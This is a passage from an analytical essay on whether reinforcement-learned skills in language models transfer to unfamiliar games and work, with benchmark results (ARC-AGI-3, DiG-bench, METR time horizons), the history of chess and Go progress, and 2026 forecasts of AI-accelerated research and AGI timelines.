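The easiest way to study this question in language models is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. Cheng and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. They trained both models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. Each step used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts per model.

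Qwen and Gemma both improved at mathematics. On tests outside mathematics, one model often improved while the other got worse. On BoxNet, the planning puzzle, Qwen's accuracy rose and Gemma's fell. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming, but not in every other area.

Cheng and colleagues explain this with their theory that RL changes how often a model chooses each strategy. The change spreads to other problems that look similar to the model. With a single training problem $x$, the probability of strategy $z$ on a new problem $x'$ becomes

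$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid x') \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x)}\right]^{c}$$

where $c$ measures how much the model's internal descriptions of the two problems overlap. Suppose that on the training problem, the model used algebra half the time and went through the cases one by one the other half. After RL it uses algebra 90% of the time. On a new problem, it originally chose algebra 30% of the time. If the overlap is 1, that share rises to 79%. If the overlap is 0.5, it rises to 56%, and with no overlap it stays at 30%.

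This helps if the new problem needs algebra, in which case the training has transferred. But if the problem can only be solved case by case, the model now picks the right strategy 21% of the time instead of 70%, and has in effect lost the ability to solve it. The theory makes strong simplifying assumptions, such as that the training problems don't overlap. But it does explain the otherwise puzzling fact that improvement in mathematics was a poor predictor of how performance changed in other domains.

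Skills learned by imitation transferred less well. Cheng and colleagues also trained both models on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse at everything they tested outside mathematics. Qwen also lost a good deal of its earlier ability, but it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning and beat the RL-trained versions on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Qwen probably did better because the larger model came from the same family.

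Playing simple games may also improve a model's reasoning. In 2025, Bo Liu and colleagues used a self-play method called SPIRAL to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. They reported gains of 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% in general reasoning, more than the model gained from imitating 25,000 games by an expert player. They attribute the gains to habits that are useful in poker, such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

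Merely beginning its answers with "Alright" had made the base model of Qwen3-4B better at mathematics, so it evidently has skill that it uses badly. Almost any training that makes such a model work through a problem in an orderly way might raise its scores, which could explain at least part of the gain. When Liu and colleagues applied SPIRAL to a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, the average gain was only 2%.

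### Games without instructions

These experiments used small models and short training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows what went into training the strongest models, so researchers test them on tasks that are unlikely to have been part of that training. The best-known test of this kind is a set of 135 small games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has up to seven possible actions, and must find out what the actions do and how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set.

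The score depends on how quickly the player learns. If a person needs $h$ actions for a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI earns

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

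The human figures come from tests on 458 members of the public, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it. So the statement that people can solve all the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

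In March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3's private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them. However, the run cost about $340 per game, much more than a human tester, who received about $13 per game attempted plus $5 for each one completed.

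The harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back, caused some of the low scores before September. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% also comes from a harness that keeps its reasoning. Its best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model has only the notes it chooses to write.

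ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by November several companies had models near the top, while others had made little progress. ARC-AGI-2, in the table below, is an older test with similar coloured grids, but there the model only infers a rule from examples and doesn't act.

| Model (autumn 2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
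| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the older test but 70 points apart on the newer one. Being good at inferring rules from given examples evidently doesn't guarantee being good at finding them by experiment. Some of the gap may come from the harness, since the list doesn't separate the two kinds.

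### Programming as a way into new games

Specialised systems achieved top scores on the public games before general models did. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Tycho, whose developers reported a score of 100% in July. Such systems don't always work on games their designers haven't seen. The ARC Prize team tested a harness built around a few public games, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

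A more general design lets the model write a program that describes the game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, have the model work in a loop:

1. It writes code that predicts what the screen will show after each action.
2. The harness runs this code on every move made so far and reports each wrong prediction.
3. The model searches for a winning sequence of moves inside its own program, which costs no actions in the game.
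4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

This is a world model, like MuZero's, but MuZero had to adjust its weights over weeks of play for each Atari game. Here the weights don't change, and the model builds a usable account of a game within tens or hundreds of actions, though the games are much simpler than most Atari games. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the public games with an ordinary coding harness and 99.2% with Schema. When Zeng and colleagues made a weaker model describe the rules in prose instead of code, its score on the ten hardest games fell from 72.9% to 58.8%.

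The same harness helped on MazeBench, a 3D world of 256 rooms in which the player collects gems. GPT-6 Astra found 33 of the 100 gems in 36 hours, slightly more than the median of 29 among the fifty best human players. Early on, it discovered that a player on ice slides until something stops them. About 25,000 moves later, it used that rule to plan a 38-move route through a new ice maze, and all its predictions along the route were correct.

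This looks like real transfer, and RL probably contributed to it. Companies have trained their models heavily on code because a program can check it, and programming also helps the models understand a game nobody has explained. GPT-6 Astra does something similar without Schema. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners for each game. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from RL.

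### Newer tests and an obscure board game

By September 2026, companies had had almost six months to study the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A newer test, *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), gives them less opportunity to prepare. It contains 70 text games with hidden rules, such as lilies growing only on the graves of roses. At least one person beat every game on their first attempt, though the players were mostly people who enjoy puzzles, and some needed more than an hour.

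The best model the researchers tested in full, Claude Opus 5, won 50 of the 70 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won only 18, but it won 69 when the researchers told it the rules, so its difficulty was almost entirely in discovering the rules rather than in using them. Gemini and people needed about the same number of steps on the levels that both beat.

DiG-bench uses short strings of text so that models can't fail because of weak spatial reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 also gives models text, but the text describes a 64-by-64 grid in which they have to make out shapes. When Battleday and colleagues rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games in their own format, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people needed. In March it had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's private games. Five games are a small sample, and the official harness may have held the model back in March. But the result suggests that gains in reasoning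 may carry over less well to tasks that depend on perception.

Battleday and colleagues also tried Prime Agent, a commercial product running Opus 5 that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. On their 20 hardest games, it did no better than Opus 5 alone. That is a clear failure of transfer, but it concerns the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra came out a few weeks after DiG-bench and won 19 of the benchmark's 21 public games with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. OpenAI had little time to train it for this test, but may well have trained it on other text games.

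Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game, has been used to test whether models improve with practice over dozens of hours. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that models scored about the same on their thirtieth playthrough as on their first. The test's developers took this as evidence that AI systems are still fairly limited by what they trained on.

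That conclusion held for about three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that GPT-6 Astra plays better than the median human participant (13 participants finished). Practice has started to help as well. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra first reached its high scores by exploiting one very strong card, as the best human player had. Epoch AI then banned the card, and the comparison with people is based on play without it.

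Learning an unfamiliar game quickly doesn't seem to be the same skill as doing office work such as taxes. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests models on realistic tax work, in which they have to search a client's records and notice what the client has overlooked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Sonnet 5.5. A *DAYJOB* attempt passes only if it meets 95% of a detailed checklist, so a failed one may still contain a lot of good work. Surge AI also sells training data, which gives it a reason to publicise what models can't do.

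### Broad transfer, or one domain after another

One interpretation of this evidence is that transfer is broad and growing. Models now learn new games about as efficiently as people, including games that came out shortly before the models did, and they have begun to improve with practice.

On the other reading, companies are covering one domain after another, and each new success shows mainly that they have turned to that domain. The ARC Prize Foundation took this view in March. It argued that models can automate a field only if pretraining has given them enough knowledge of it and a program can check their answers, so they remain tied to task-specific training. The foundation has some reason for suspicion from its own tests. Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public part of the first ARC test (quoted in Willison, 2024). Google's Gemini 3 later used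 the test's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the numbering or named the test. Sutskever expressed the same worry in his remark about the student who practises one kind of contest for 10,000 hours.

The foundation overstates the contrast between models and people when it treats human reasoning as independent of knowledge of a field. A brilliant person who has never read a tax code would also fail at tax work. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, so a company could not have reached 99.9% by memorising, though it could have trained on thousands of invented games of the same general kind. ARC Prize itself now calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have fixed rules and a definite goal.

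The two readings differ less than they seem to. The Adaptive Agent practised on so many tasks that it learned how to learn new ones, but only in the kind of world it trained in. Something similar may be happening on a larger scale as companies train models on more kinds of task, with each addition making a wider range of related tasks easy. The evidence so far fits this account better than either extreme, since transfer is strong between tasks that a model can turn into text or code and then check, and weak or unpredictable beyond them.

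Two matched tests could help show whether skill transfers broadly or companies are covering domains one by one. Researchers would write two tests, equally hard for people, in a field that no company is known to train for, then publish one and keep the other secret, including its subject. If transfer is broad, the next generation of models should improve on both by about the same amount, but if companies are covering domains individually, scores should jump on the published test and hardly move on the secret one. DiG-bench, with 21 public games and 49 private ones, allows only a partial version of this comparison, because training on the public games would also help with the private ones.

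A company could answer this question more directly by training a leading model twice from the same base, once with its full set of RL tasks and once with only mathematics and code, and then testing both versions on unfamiliar games and a client's tax records. Cheng and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment and got opposite results for two models, but no company has published a large one.

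## What game-playing progress says about the speed of the path

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, guessed it would take another ten years, but AlphaGo beat a professional the next year. Hassabis says AlphaGo reached its milestone a decade before many experts thought possible. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that a program would beat a professional at Go rose from 30% before the match against Fan Hui to 90% after it.

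Forecasts about chess had been wrong in the other direction, by being too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took 40. Coulom's guess was reasonable for programs like his own, which judged positions by playing them out more or less at random, but it proved too cautious because DeepMind found a better method.

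### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view that one could.

As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected AI to depend on large amounts of accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies, which would keep any one project from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero was trained without the Go knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries, yet it played better than its predecessor, had a simpler design, and was built by a single laboratory. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any person.

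Yudkowsky had expected such a leap to come from an AI that improved itself. AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself, so he concluded that very fast progress doesn't require self-improvement. He accepted that Go is a closed system and that the program was not a general AI. But if general ability had to come slowly, one field at a time, he didn't think a system without it should have improved so fast.

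Hanson replied that computer science has produced many simple tools that are superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most practical problems require complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. A new tool is therefore little evidence that a few simple ones will be enough for everything in the economy. He thought progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

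Language models have since supported Yudkowsky on simplicity, because one kind of network trained to predict text acquired skills in hundreds of fields. Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long. But no single project has moved far ahead of the others, since models from three companies scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 this autumn. Yudkowsky later said that systems which improve through scale alone make it more plausible that AI could stay for a while above human level but short of superintelligence.

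### Decades for the field, hours for the program

AlphaZero's four hours of training are often set beside the centuries people have spent studying chess. The history of computer chess and computer Go gives a very different picture of how long progress took:

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| A program beats weak amateurs | 1967 (Mac Hack) | 1968 (Albert Zobrist's program) |
| First win against a grandmaster or, in Go, a professional, without a handicap | 1988 (Deep Thought) | October 2015 (AlphaGo) |
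| Victory over one of the world's best players in a match | 1997 (Deep Blue) | March 2016 (AlphaGo) |
| Training time, from random play, to pass an earlier champion program | 4 hours (AlphaZero passes Stockfish) | 36 hours (AlphaGo Zero passes the version that beat Lee Sedol) |

Computers took 30 years to get from weak amateur to champion in chess and 48 in Go. Go programs were very weak for much of that time. In 1998 a strong amateur gave one of the best programs a 29-stone head start and still won. In 2008 a program with a nine-stone head start beat a professional, and seven years later AlphaGo beat one without a head start.

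The hours in the last row measure a single run of a finished method. They leave out the years researchers spent inventing tree search and neural networks, the earlier versions of AlphaGo, and the development of the chips. They also don't show how much computing went into each hour. AlphaZero's four hours of training would have taken more than two years on one chip instead of 5,000.

The time the field took includes all of this, as well as long periods when few people worked on the problem and computers were too slow. If computing power doubled every two years, computers would have become about 33,000 times faster between 1967 and 1997. A field can therefore seem to make little progress for decades because computers are still too slow.

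Progress toward general AI looks more like the gradual progress of game-playing research as a whole than like AlphaZero's rapid improvement in a single training run. AlphaZero could improve so much in one run because it had a complete method, an exact simulator and a clear score. Nobody has all three for the full range of human work, and each new language model closes only part of the gap. A single run could bring similarly rapid progress later if researchers find a method that works for every subject and can get enough feedback to use it.

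But even the field's progress can speed up near the end. Chess programs took nine years to go from first beating a grandmaster to beating the champion, mostly through faster hardware and better search. In Go, where the method had changed, the corresponding step took five months. Yudkowsky is right that decades of weak play don't guarantee a slow finish. Two games with such different results are a poor basis for predicting a date, though, and general models now have their own track record.

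### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, so that the researchers know how long each one takes. The models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs.

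A model with a long horizon can't necessarily complete tasks of that length reliably. If $h$ is 27 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 80% chance at tasks that take a person just under seven hours, and a 99% chance at tasks that take a person 16 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring the 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

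The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (196 days) from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means the horizon now grows tenfold each year instead of a little over threefold. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Reaching 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would take another 22 months at the current pace, or three and a half years at the old one.

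This progress is very fast, but it came through a series of models rather than one leap. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. By then, the doubling time had fallen from 185 days in 2024 to about 135, but there had been no very large jumps.

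A single measurement can mislead in either direction. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. If the old and new task sets are comparable, the November figure of 27 hours is quite close to her original forecast.

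The trend has held up well under reanalysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of error would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At today's pace, an error of that size would shift the date of any milestone by only about four months.

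A doubling is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress look greater than it was, but not the progress since March 2025, which began above 30 minutes.

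Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no scale measures AI ability in equal units, as a thermometer measures temperature. Without such a scale, the claim that general ability is growing exponentially has no clear meaning. Elo ratings at least predict how often one player will beat another, but general work has no equivalent contest.

### Work that is hard to score

METR's longest time horizons come from tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

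The November update therefore added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI that METR's staff might use in their own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best model's designs were "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model's had been clearly below it. METR has too few judgement tasks to calculate a doubling time for them.

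Agents' time horizons appear to be much shorter on companies' own work than on METR's tasks. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents complete 46% of them. That suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's top figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

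Unlike a test, delegated work may begin with a vague request from a colleague or depend on things the agent was never told, and somebody has to want the result. If the horizon for such work also grew tenfold a year, a ninefold gap would amount to a delay of about a year. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. If that continues, the delay will get longer.

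### A learning rule that a machine discovered

Self-play made AlphaZero strong because each improvement gave it a better opponent. The closest equivalent for AI research is AI that improves AI, one of the four routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. A DeepMind team that included Silver built a small version of this for reinforcement learning, described in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, Nature, October 2025).

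People normally write the rule that turns an agent's experience into changes in its network. Oh and colleagues let a second network learn that rule:

1. Many agents play different Atari games. Besides its policy, each agent produces some extra predictions, whose meaning nobody has specified.
2. The second network looks at an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and gives it targets for its policy and predictions.
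3. The agent adjusts its own network to come closer to those targets, then keeps playing.
4. After several such updates, the training procedure calculates how different targets would have changed the agents' rewards. It adjusts the second network in the direction that would have raised them.

If $\eta$ stands for the weights of the second network and $\theta$ for those of an agent that learned from it, the aim is

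$$\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta_{\eta})\right]$$

where $J$ is the agent's total reward and the average runs over games and agents. Silver and Sutton's scheme for rewards has the same two levels, except that there the upper level adjusts the reward instead of the learning rule.

The resulting rule, Disco57, is named after the 57 Atari games the agents played. With the best and worst quarters of the results left out, agents that used it averaged 13.86 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. No rule designed by people had scored as high, including MuZero's. Disco57 also beat the established rules on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used to discover it. A second version that learned from 103 environments did better still on several unfamiliar tasks, so more varied experience produced a more general rule.

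The discovery took about 600 million steps per game, equal to three ordinary training runs, and used 1,024 chip cores for 64 hours. That is little compared with years of work by researchers, and the result is good evidence that a machine can improve a central part of reinforcement learning.

However, this was only one pass through a loop. People designed the networks, chose the games and wrote the procedure that trained the second network. Disco57 improved the agents but not the procedure used to discover it, so the next discovery would not automatically be faster. The games also provided an exact score for every candidate rule.

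### AI in the research laboratory

Language models now work on a much wider range of research problems. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

The best outside evidence on how much this speeds up progress comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. Over the year to October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before, although METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns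 that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing. If computing grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms in turn requires both labour $L$ and computing for experiments $C$. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

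$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

With $C$ fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelvefold.

Her formula lets labour replace experiments without limit. Suppose instead that a quarter of every project consists of waiting for experiments that no amount of cleverness can shorten. Both assumptions fit a tenfold speedup of researchers about equally well, but they lead to very different futures:

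| Speedup of researchers | Faster discovery under Cotra's formula | Faster discovery if a quarter of the time is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 32-fold | 4.0-fold |

We therefore can't tell from today's overall speedup whether an explosion will follow. One is possible in the second column's case, but not in the third's unless AI also finds ways to learn more from each experiment or to make many more chips. Chip production would increase slowly, since factories take years to build.

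Experiments are also much less plentiful than games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, but a full-scale test of a new way to train a leading model can take months. Researchers use smaller tests to save time, but these can lead them to choose the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues, for example, found that a method that did better early on had a lower ceiling.

The need for human judgement may be the hardest limit to remove. An AI can try thousands of changes to a program when a score identifies the best one, as AlphaEvolve does. Deciding which question to study, or whether a test measures anything important, is more like the evaluation-design task for which METR's staff found no usable answer. If AI gets good at that kind of work, much less of the research will be left for people to do. Until then, faster coding and experiments will leave researchers with more results to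 assess.

### Dated forecasts

In January 2026, Hassabis forecast that AGI was five to ten years away. This forecast rests on his demanding definition of AGI and on the breakthroughs he thinks are still missing. Besides those already mentioned, heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* lists more efficient handling of context, since today's models give equal attention to everything in it. If one of these breakthroughs came early, his forecast would presumably change.

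Legg gives a 50% chance of what he calls minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI within a decade, according to a summary of Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He had already given 2028 as his central estimate on his blog in 2011, based largely on the growth of computing power, so AlphaGo, which came later, can't be the reason for his date. His forecast deserves some credit because he has kept to it through 14 years of surprises. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but this is a company target, and OpenAI met its previous target by its own measurements.

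The shortest forecasts come from the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

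METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that by November below 4%. Several simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched the new estimate, the median arrival date was February 2027.

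Cotra goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But she, Mowshowitz and Lifland's group all rely heavily on the same assessment of one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. The forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, although Lifland and colleagues urge companies to slow down.
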